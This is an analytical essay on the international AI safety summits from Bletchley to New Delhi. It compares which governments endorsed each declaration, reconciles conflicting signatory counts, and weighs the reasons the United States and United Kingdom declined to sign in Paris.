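Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the ministers' statement. Mexico and New Zealand are new, though New Zealand was the one that had not yet joined the Bletchley text. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which lists participants for both days, helps distinguish the countries that stayed away from the one that attended but did not endorse the statement.

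| | Endorsed the ministers' statement | Did not endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| On the participants list | The ten inner-group countries; India, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates | China |
| Not on the participants list | Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria | Brazil, Ireland |

Eight countries endorsed the statement without appearing on the British list. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), names 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. These are the governments on the British list except Italy, which may have joined only the leaders. Adding the European Commission and the UN gives 21 delegations, the number in Asia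 Business Daily's *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. By this count, nine of the 27 countries that endorsed the statement, a third, apparently had no delegation at the session, although the text was "based on the discussion" there. They may have commented on drafts from home, but their names are weaker evidence of input than those of countries that took part.

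Brazil and Ireland were probably invited. In a programme with the same title as the participants list, the UK government expected ministers from 30 countries, and the 28 Bletchley signatories plus Mexico and New Zealand make 30. CSIS also reports that Seoul used the Bletchley invitation list. The hosts' documents do not explain why the two countries were absent, and their absence is not evidence that they disliked the text. Ireland also had some connection to the statement because the EU, of which it is a member, endorsed it.

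China's case is different because its government was there. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign, and neither gave a reason. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, British officials said only that China had "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that they looked forward to more. Yang (2024), in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*, covered the leaders' declaration for China Daily without mentioning any Chinese objection to it.

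China had endorsed a similarly non-binding text only six months earlier, so the change is informative but hard to interpret. The evidence shows that China did not endorse the later text, but not why. Beijing may have disliked the wording, or it may have been unwilling to endorse the next stage of a process whose leaders' meetings it could not join. The hosts may also never have asked for its endorsement.

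### Is a smaller group defensible?

The best argument for an inner group is that some test results are dangerous. A report that a model can help someone make a pathogen, including the prompts used, would help anyone who wanted to make one. Canada's institute, in a paper that the UK AI Security Institute summarises, argues that evaluators should be as open as they can but withhold sensitive test data on weapons and cyberattacks, along with methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Its other reason for secrecy is that test questions can leak into a model's training data, which spoils the test because the model can then score well from memory.

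The companies' position strengthens this argument, because they give Britain access voluntarily and could withdraw it if they expected information about their models' weaknesses to reach 28 governments, some of them rivals of the United States. The Carnegie Endowment calls cooperation between China and the West on AI "often technically inadvisable", but it also thinks Britain and China need to engage narrowly on AI that terrorists might misuse or that might escape control.

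Secrecy justifies restricting who sees the test results, but the states outside the inner group also had no part in deciding which risks to test for first and how to test for them. Most of that work needs no secrets, as the network's public guidance shows, and those states might have improved it. The ministers in Seoul recognised that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and a network with one African member and none from Latin America or South Asia is badly placed to supply that diversity.

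Secrecy does not explain who was admitted either. If members were chosen for trustworthiness, it is hard to see why Switzerland was left out. If they were chosen for their ability to run tests, most of the inner group would not have qualified in November 2023, and Germany did not decide to create its own institute until 2026. The membership looks more like an existing circle of allies and partners than a group selected by either criterion. This weakens the claim that the job required these particular members, though it does not make them a bad choice.

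Leaving China out also weakens output legitimacy, because governments in a testing network without China may learn of a dangerous Chinese model only after its release. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI but does not speak for the Chinese government, told the ministers in Seoul that testing needed a network covering "the key hubs of frontier AI development", so that governments would learn of a dangerous capability wherever it appeared. He pointed out that a think tank and two laboratories with Chinese government backing were already running safety tests.

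The testing statement opens by "building on the Bletchley Declaration", so the inner group presented its plan as the continuation of a text that 28 countries had endorsed. Eighteen of those countries had no part in the plan. They were not misled, since the programme announced a separate small meeting, and they got something in return through the scientific report. But their endorsements do not show that they supported the testing arrangements, although they made the process behind them look broader than it was. The gap between endorsing a plan and taking part in it was plainer in Seoul, where Rwanda endorsed a plan to share datasets through safety institutes and similar bodies, yet it has no seat in the network that the institutes formed.

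Giving other countries a way to join would answer much of this objection. At Bletchley, the smaller group said it would seek to cooperate with more countries and help developing ones build the capacity to test. Kenya's membership of the network is a step in that direction. But neither the Statement of Intent nor the later membership announcements set out conditions for joining, so Nigeria or Brazil could not learn from them how to join.

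## Why did the United States and the United Kingdom not sign in Paris?

France made its summit larger than the earlier ones. The AI Action Summit of February 2025 had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, with around 100 side events over ten days. India co-chaired it, becoming the first developing country to help run one of the summits.

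The French government had more than one reason to hold a large summit. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* gives a reason that concerns input legitimacy. People around the world had told the organisers that they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a part in designing and governing it. CSIS stresses that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract interest and investment to the French AI sector, and he announced commitments of more than €109 billion. CSIS thinks the size of the meeting helped with that aim but made consensus much harder to reach.

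The theme also shifted from frontier risks to adoption, jobs, culture and the environment. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The American and British governments, which had done the most to set up the testing of frontier models, came to a summit with a much larger guest list and a different subject, and neither endorsed its closing text.

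### How many countries signed?

News reports put the number of signatories anywhere from 57 to 64, partly because the Élysée, the French president's office, published a faulty list. Its English press release of 11 February numbers 73 signatories, but Estonia appears twice and 15 entries are organisations, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. That leaves 57 countries, the number Tasioulas, Cofone and Green give in *Expert Comment*. It is unclear whether the organisations endorsed the statement or only took part in the summit.

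The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a French version with the same date, corrects the list. It removes the duplicate entry for Estonia, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It lists 58 countries. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website has the same names, and Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) report the same total in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*.

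Most of the other figures seem to come from different ways of counting. The 60 "countries" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* are probably the 58 plus the two organisations. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, reports 60 governments as well as the EU and the African Union, so it presumably counts those two twice.

Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* and Climate Action both give a figure of 61 countries, which may reflect late signatures. On the day the statement came out, Reuters reported that the Élysée had said more countries could sign in the following hours. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, one more than Climate Action's total of 61 countries and the two organisations, and the difference has no obvious explanation. Late signatures can't fully account for the higher figures, because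 an official copy with 61 countries omits the United Arab Emirates, which is on both 58-country lists. Either the Emirates withdrew or one of the lists is wrong. The 58-country list is safer to use because two governments published it with identical names.

All 27 EU members are on the Paris list. Their governments had voted unanimously for the EU's endorsement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Most of the growth in the list since Bletchley came from the EU, whose members make up 21 of the 36 countries that were not among the original 28. Brazil, China and Ireland, all missing from the ministers' statement in Seoul, are on the Paris list.

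### Six countries were missing, not two

The headlines were about the United States and the United Kingdom, but four other governments that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are also missing from the 58-country list. All four had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul too.

| Bletchley country | Seoul ministers' statement | Paris statement | Public reason for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Endorsed | Absent | None on the day; general remarks later |
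| United Kingdom | Endorsed | Absent | Yes, in general terms |
| Israel | Endorsed | Absent | None |
| Philippines | Endorsed | Absent | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Endorsed | Absent | None |
| Türkiye | Endorsed | Absent | None |
| United Arab Emirates | Endorsed | On the 58-country lists, missing from a 61-country copy | None |

As with Brazil and Ireland in Seoul, a country missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign. Paris more than doubled the number of countries on the list, but a fifth of the original Bletchley group was missing, including governments other than the United States and the United Kingdom.

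### What did the American government object to?

Reuters noted that the US government did not immediately explain why it had not signed. The closest thing to an explanation at the time was Vice President Vance's speech to the assembled leaders on the morning of 11 February. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would favour the companies already in the lead and paralyse a promising technology. He said his government would keep American AI the world's "gold standard", resist excessive regulation, keep AI free of "ideological bias" and look after workers.

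Vance was open to international rules, but he asked for ones that foster AI instead of strangling it. His specific complaints were about the EU's data protection rules and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He said that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

None of this fully explains the refusal, because the Paris statement is non-binding. A government could dislike the Digital Services Act and still endorse a statement about closing digital divides.

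People who followed the talks gave more specific reasons. An official from a signatory country who was at the negotiations said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a Financial Times report reposted by Unique Tokens. CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* says the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN.

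The final text only partly matches the last of these accounts. The signatories made sustainability a priority and reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance under the UN. But neither the final text nor the draft of 30 January that Transformer published mentions existential risk. If anyone objected to a mention of it, the objection must have concerned another draft.

A year later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, came closer to confirming the rest. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled Vance's speech and then told the audience in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and warned against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".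 He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue, which the signatories in Paris had promised to start, maintained an atmosphere of fear.

Kratsios was describing current policy rather than explaining the previous year's decision, and the policy may have hardened in between. But the objections he listed closely match the reports from Paris, and he made them under his own name.

Some of the objections probably mattered more than others. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that the United States later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and MeriTalk, an American outlet on government technology, notes that this text also acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. So a passage on the environment was not enough to stop the United States from endorsing a declaration. The commitment to UN governance and the prominent use of "Inclusive and Sustainable" in the French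 title are more likely reasons for its refusal in Paris.

China's signature is a less likely reason for the US refusal. Vance did warn other countries that AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (as quoted by DW), but the United States had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China and would do the same with the New Delhi declaration.

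The timing made a US refusal more likely, whatever the statement's wording. Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks, and Worldcrunch describes the statement as the first international document drafted since his return. The Financial Times quoted Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Vance's speech a complete reversal of the Biden administration's position. A new government can easily show such a break by declining to sign the kind of text its predecessor signed.

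### What did the British government object to?

The British government gave its reasons at once and has since repeated them in nearly the same words. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or do enough on "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The minister responsible for AI said there were parts of the text "that we didn't quite agree with", as Figueiredo and Hersey reported.

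Members of Parliament and peers tried to find out which parts of the declaration the government objected to. In February, Lord Vallance, a science minister, answered a written question about whether the government meant to suggest amendments. He repeated the spokesperson's sentence and named no amendment, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. In April, Baroness Kramer asked him in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to the record on the same site. When another peer raised the matter in July, Twycross (2025) replied by letter for the government, again giving the two original reasons and no details.

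Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, gave the most informative answer on 7 March. Parallel Parliament records her as saying that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had not been able to agree on every part. So British officials had tried to change the statement and had failed, at least in part, before declining to endorse it.

Clark also pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* confirms the first of these, naming the United Kingdom as a fellow member of a coalition on AI's environmental impact. The coalition had 91 partners, ten of them countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable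 path* (2025).

This makes it hard to believe that Britain declined to sign because of sustainability. No British official complained about the language on inclusion either. Both objections fit only the American refusal.

### Was the text too weak on safety for Britain?

The Paris statement gives some support to the security half of the British explanation. Its section on safety singles out only the risk to "information integrity", and not the misuse and loss of control that had worried governments at Bletchley. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the final statement with an early draft, in which the signatories committed to monitoring progress on the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. In the final version they only "note" those commitments. The final version also dropped the draft's mention of the work of the network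 of AI safety institutes, which Britain had helped to found.

The French made at least one of these cuts before any last-minute bargaining, because the draft of 30 January already had the weaker verb. British officials therefore had time to object, and Clark's answer suggests that they did.

A footnote in the Élysée's English release slightly complicates the British case by limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". If Britain wanted something on military AI, it was asking for something it had not sought in its own declaration. But national security also covers crimes such as using a model to break into a hospital's computers, and the footnote doesn't exclude those.

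Britain's complaint about global governance is weaker. Britain had drafted the Bletchley Declaration and co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul texts, and none of these documents described how any global arrangement would work in practice. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the Paris statement the government disagreed with.

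One person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", whereas the official complaint was that it was too vague. Both may be true, since a text can be too vague in one passage and too restrictive in another. But a single anonymous remark is weak evidence, and no minister has repeated it.

### Was Britain following the United States?

Many observers at the time linked the British refusal to relations with the United States. Tasioulas and colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, attributed it to strategic alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. That preference is hard to reconcile with the government's request for more on security. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a chance to keep working closely with American partners. Trump had also just decided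 on steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect Britain, and the BBC described the government as anxious to stay on good terms with him.

Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft statement was little more than platitudes, that signing it would not serve the new American administration, and that if the Americans declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Bradley did not speak for the government, but he knew the British side, and he thought Britain's decision should depend partly on the American one.

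The British government denied that its decision was linked to the American one. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesperson said. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports that a minister, Alex Norris, also denied that Britain was simply following the United States. These denials are very weak evidence, because a government that had followed the United States would have said the same.

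Britain's actions are better evidence of its motives than its statements. It joined the sustainability coalition on the same day, although the Norwegian government's list of members does not include the United States. A government intent on pleasing the Trump administration would be unlikely to have picked that subject. However, few people noticed the coalition, while journalists in Paris were watching who signed the summit statement.

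The most plausible account is that Britain had a real but modest objection about security, and that the American refusal made it much easier to act on. Had the United States signed, Britain would have been the only G7 country to stay out, at a summit in a series it had founded. Once the United States refused, Britain could refuse without being alone, and signing would have meant siding with the EU against an ally that was about to impose tariffs. This is an inference from the incentives, and no published document confirms it, but it explains why a government that agreed with "much of" a non-binding text would decline to sign it without ever naming the words it disliked.

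### What did the refusals do to the statement's authority?

Rishi Sunak defended inviting China to Bletchley by arguing that a serious strategy needs the leading AI powers. That argument applies even more strongly to the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. One of the priorities in the Paris statement was to avoid market concentration, and the companies this most directly concerns are American. The signatories can still regulate those companies in their own markets, as the EU does, but they could already do that before the statement. So the statement lost some output legitimacy when the United States did not sign.

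The effect on consent is smaller, because dozens of democracies did sign. But Buchanan and Keohane ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, and an endorsement of a summit text seems to last about as long as the government that gave it. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and its successor dropped the approach without withdrawing from anything or notifying anyone.

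Confidence in the summits also fell, though it is hard to say how much the refusals contributed. CSIS found that news coverage focused mostly on the countries that had not signed, and Tasioulas and colleagues thought the two refusals were perhaps more significant than the declaration. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and concentrating instead on existing commitments at the UN and elsewhere. They blamed the lack of tangible results, for which the United States and the United Kingdom were not solely responsible.

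The refusals arguably showed the opposite, that endorsement still mattered. If nobody had cared who signed, Britain could have signed and avoided months of questions in Parliament. *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised the decision on the day. Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told the BBC that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the text so vague. It would not have done so if it thought that nobody would attach any meaning to a signature.

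This argument is right but incomplete, because people drew mostly political conclusions from the signatures. They asked whether Britain stood with Europe or with the United States, and hardly anyone asked what the 58 signatories would now do differently. Refusing did the American government little political harm, since Trump's supporters had no fondness for statements about inclusion and sustainability. It did Britain somewhat more harm, so Britain probably did have an objection. The two governments also had opposite complaints: the United States thought the text went too far towards global governance, and Britain said it was not clear enough on the subject.

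The United States and the United Kingdom were among the eleven participants that agreed on a text in Seoul, but neither signed in Paris, where over 100 countries took part. The American government had changed between the two summits, and the new one would presumably have refused the Paris text at a smaller meeting too. The size of the summit may have mattered indirectly, because a host that wants to draw in developing countries has good reason to write about inclusion and digital divides. But size did not keep the United States from endorsing the New Delhi text a year later, along with more than 80 other governments, well above the number that had signed in Paris.

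## Who came to New Delhi, and who signed there?

Hundreds of thousands of people came to India's summit over six days, and the venue was open to the public for the first couple of them, according to Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in India's technology ministry, said opening the venue was a deliberate attempt to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers on AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

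Estimates of attendance vary. Brookings put it at 300,000. News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw, the technology minister, put the number of visitors at more than 500,000 on 20 February. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a blog post from an Indian government agency for digital services, gives about 600,000 people in person and more than 900,000 online views. None of these sources explains the counting method, and the organisers may have counted people once for each day they attended.

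Whichever figure is right, it isn't comparable with the limit of about 100 at Bletchley. That limit applied to people taking part in the discussions, whereas Vaishnaw was counting visitors to an exhibition. The exhibition and the leaders' meeting were largely on different days. When the leaders met on Thursday 19 February, the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons, and Perrigo reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty.

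The number of governments is a better basis for comparison. About 118 countries took part, according to a Press Trust of India report in The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), but not all of them sent senior people. Two days before the opening, India's foreign ministry expected 20 leaders and ministerial delegations from more than 45 countries (Babushahi's *20 world leaders to gather for India-AI Impact Summit* (2026)). Even if no country was in both groups, about 65 governments would have had a leader or minister in New Delhi, while 86 countries endorsed the declaration when it came out. If the forecast was right, roughly twenty of them endorsed it through ambassadors or officials, or from their capitals. Their endorsements count just as much, but are weaker evidence that they discussed the text with anyone.

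### How the count reached 92

India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. The government said it waited until Saturday to maximise the number of signatories, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. Vaishnaw told reporters on the Friday that there was "huge consensus" on the text and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", which he hoped would pass 80 (Common Dreams (2026)). Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) quotes him as saying that the previous summit had about 60 signatories and that India had already passed 70, though he did not name the countries.

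The list of signatories grew after the declaration was published. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that three more countries were announced on 24 February. Two Indian government copies of the declaration show the list before and after that announcement.

| Version of the list | Countries | Organisations | Total | Added since the previous version |
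|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 | |
| Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| Announced 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. These figures are consistent, unlike the conflicting totals from Paris, so the count of 90 countries is reliable. Colombia must have joined after the announcement of 24 February, but the ministry's copy does not give the date.

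The extra day makes the total harder to interpret. India openly held back a finished text to collect signatures and compared its tally with the last host's, treating the number as an achievement in itself. The total therefore partly reflects how hard Indian diplomats worked, as well as how many governments wanted the declaration.

The late additions to the list also show that a missing name may mean very little. Guatemala was not on the list on 21 February but was there three days later, and there is no sign that it had objected to anything.

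### Who joined and who dropped out

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the New Delhi list. Of the 58 countries on the Paris list, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 51 endorsed again in New Delhi and seven did not. Also missing are the African Union Commission, which endorsed in Paris, and Côte d'Ivoire and Moldova, which are not among the 58 but seem to have joined the Paris statement later. The New Delhi list includes 39 countries that are not among the 58.

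| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris (58-country list) | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Djibouti, Monaco, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, Vatican | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Russia | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the governments that dropped out is known to have publicly explained why. Nigeria's absence is the most surprising, because it had endorsed all three earlier texts. It apparently endorsed the Seoul text without sending a delegation, so not sending a minister to New Delhi would not by itself explain its absence. Nigeria may have disliked the New Delhi text, or nobody in Abuja may have dealt with the request in time.

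Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia endorsed the New Delhi text after endorsing none of the earlier ones. The change of host probably explains much of this. Britain had weighed national security in choosing its guests, while India has working relations with all four governments, buys oil from Russia and shares a border with Myanmar. Signing also helped the four governments, which are all under US sanctions, because appearing on the same list as the G7 countries makes them look like ordinary members of international society. They gained this without taking on any obligations, so one can infer hardly anything about their plans for AI from their signatures.

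The list also includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. The governments may not have known who else would be on it when they agreed, since Vaishnaw was still withholding the names from the press the day before publication. But they knew once it was published, and none withdrew. Every name on the Belgrade embassy's early copy is still on the foreign ministry's later one.

### China's small delegation and the clash of dates

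The Lunar New Year fell on 17 February, the second day of the summit, and Ramadan began on the 18th or 19th, depending on the country. These holidays may have made the delegations smaller, but they don't explain which countries did not endorse the declaration. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and many other Muslim-majority countries endorsed it, so Ramadan is a poor explanation for why Türkiye didn't.

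China took part officially but kept a low profile. Perrigo called it "all but absent" and pointed to the holiday. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG, 2026) records that Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, addressed the plenary on 19 February and presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Officials from the foreign ministry and the embassy also came. Wu Zhaohui, who represented China at Bletchley, held the same rank in the same ministry as Chen. Judging by rank, China took New Delhi as seriously as Bletchley but less seriously than Paris, where it had sent a vice premier.

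China also contributed before the summit began. According to I-AIIG, its vice dean, Liang Zheng, joined several rounds of preparatory talks in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. This is the institute's account of its own work, and it does not show whether anyone adopted the recommendations. But it means China's small presence at the summit is not good evidence that it had no input.

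India probably wanted China to take part but was not prepared to move the summit to get a bigger delegation. The date of the Lunar New Year is known years in advance, and a host that badly wanted a large Chinese delegation would have avoided that week. But India had sent China an official invitation, according to Indian media reports cited by Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper. NDTV quoted India's consul general in Shanghai, who described China's acceptance as a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries. A host that wanted to keep China away would not have publicized its acceptance.

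### Why did the United States endorse this text?

Michael Kratsios gave his speech rejecting global governance of AI on Friday 20 February. It was so blunt that Common Dreams, an American news site, wrote that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration. *India AI Summit draws USD 250 bn infra commitments*, in the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior, cited sources the same day who said it would. India's list of endorsers, published the next evening, included the United States.

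The speech and the endorsement do not formally contradict each other. The New Delhi text describes its initiatives as voluntary and, unlike the Paris statement, contains no promise to start a dialogue on AI governance under the UN. Brookings took the endorsement as a possible sign that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation while it still opposes binding rules and new international bodies. MeriTalk noted that the declaration's emphasis on industry-led measures matches the Trump administration's position.

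That explains why the United States could endorse the text, but not why it chose to. In the same speech, Kratsios had warned other countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts, and a declaration that requires nothing of anyone fits that description well. The other American business in New Delhi that week suggests a more convincing motive.

On the day Kratsios spoke, the United States and India signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today. India also signed the Pax Silica Declaration that day. Republic World's *Want to Work With India So That World Reaps Benefits of AI* describes Pax Silica as the US State Department's leading initiative on AI and supply-chain security, meant for "allies and trusted partners". According to Fortune, the initiative aims to build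 secure semiconductor supply chains and counter China's AI efforts, and India's entry was a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over Russian oil. Nachiappan (2026), in *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit*, calls the two agreements "targeted strategic bargains" that tied AI governance to semiconductors, critical minerals, data-centre investment and joint research.

The American delegation had also come to sell. Kratsios argued that no country could build everything AI needs on its own, and that real sovereignty meant adopting the best available technology, by which he meant American technology. He offered to include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, and he announced new finance for developing countries and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send them technical volunteers. The official summary, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption,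 Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), gives most of its space to these offers. (It does not mention the declaration, but it seems to have come out the day before the declaration did, so the omission means little.)

A government trying to win over India and sell AI to developing countries had good reason to endorse an Indian text about spreading AI's benefits. This weakens the reading in Brookings, because even an administration with no interest in multilateral cooperation would have endorsed the text as a courtesy to the host. The endorsement therefore doesn't show whether the administration is interested in such cooperation.

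Pax Silica is a better guide to what the American government wants. On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed another Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Prokerala's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up working groups, with AI security among the proposed subjects. All the signatories except Qatar had endorsed the New Delhi text. India's membership is more informative than the declaration from its own summit, because joining a group directed at reducing dependence on China could harm its relations with Beijing.

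Britain endorsed the New Delhi text after refusing the Paris statement because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The New Delhi text has no plan for global governance either, and on security its endorsers mainly recognise that the subject is important and needs more study. A government that held firmly to those two objections would have refused again. British ministers may have thought a second refusal was not worth the trouble. But Britain has now made the same choice as the United States on two texts open to the same objections, which makes it somewhat more likely that the American decision influenced the British one in Paris.

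### Is it a common minimum or an empty list?

Indian officials described the result as a "broad-based global consensus". There is a reasonable case for a modest version of this claim. Governments that are at war or under each other's sanctions rarely sign the same text about a new technology, and this one gives them a few shared starting points: that access to AI should be wider, that AI systems need to be secure and that workers will need new skills. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's text because it disliked it, so its agreement in New Delhi was not automatic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential". He thought it mattered most that countries had made any commitments at all, and wanted them to build on these until they had binding law.

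The opposing case follows from Spence's model, in which an act is informative only if some kinds of actor find it harder than others. Suppose that half of 100 governments intend to act on a text. If all 50 of those endorse it, and so do 45 of the others, then 50 of the 95 endorsers intend to act, or about 53 per cent, and a reader learns almost nothing from the list. If endorsing were hard enough to deter all but five of the others, the share would be 50 out of 55, or 91 per cent. The New Delhi declaration looks much more like the first case, because endorsing it committed nobody to anything, and the governments under sanctions probably had reasons unrelated to AI for doing so.

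Both cases can be right, because they concern different things. The signatures are weak evidence of what any government will do, but together they are useful evidence about the text. If the United States, the European Union, China, Iran and Cuba can all endorse a declaration without changing any policy, it contains nothing that any of them finds hard to accept.

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, made a similar inference but took it further. She told AFP that the wide endorsement, above all by the country that had held out in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and not one that meaningfully protects the public. Her claim about industry approval goes beyond the evidence, because the EU, which regulates AI companies by law and often against their wishes, endorsed the same words. The list of endorsers shows that the text hinders neither the industry nor its regulators.

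The common minimum can grow, as Russell hopes, only if the governments that matter most have a reason to add to it. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House told Perrigo that the core problem was how to give competing countries and companies an incentive to sit down together. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was more pessimistic. Nearly all frontier AI comes from the United States, with a little from China, and he saw nothing that would force those two to coordinate with anyone, since they could largely do without other countries' views. If he is right, the 88 other countries on the list have very little to bargain with, and the declaration could lead to no further agreement even if it sincerely states what they have in common.

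## How much of the world do the four lists cover?

The number of endorsing countries grew from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. How much the summits' coverage grew depends on whether one counts states, people, democracies or the countries where companies build the leading models. The table uses the widest list from each summit, which for Seoul is the ministers' statement.

| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
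|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the list | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| UN members among them | 28 | 27 | 57 | 90 |
| Share of the 193 UN members | 14.5% | 14.0% | 29.5% | 46.6% |
| African states, out of 54 | 3 (6%) | 3 (6%) | 7 (13%) | 12 (22%) |
| Minimum share of world population | 50.9% | 32.9% | 46.8% | 56.5% |
| Democracies / autocracies | 18 / 10 | 17 / 10 | 40–41 / 15–16 | 56–61 / 28–33 |
| Share of the world's 87 democracies | 21% | 20% | 46–47% | 64–70% |
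| United States and China | Both | United States only | China only | Both |

The Bletchley column follows the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Counting New Zealand, which signed late, would raise the Bletchley share of UN members to 15.0 per cent. The Paris column uses the 58 names published by the Prime Minister of Canada, less the Vatican, which is not a UN member. If 61 countries signed, as press reports say, the Paris share would be 31.6 per cent at most. The New Delhi column includes the four countries that joined after publication.

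### Counting states

Even with the late signatures, only 90 UN members endorsed the New Delhi text, seven short of a majority. Another seven had endorsed an earlier text, so the four lists together cover 97 of the UN's 193 members and leave out 96. (If Côte d'Ivoire and Moldova did join the Paris statement late, the figures are 99 and 94.) Eighteen countries are on all four lists, not including the United States or China.

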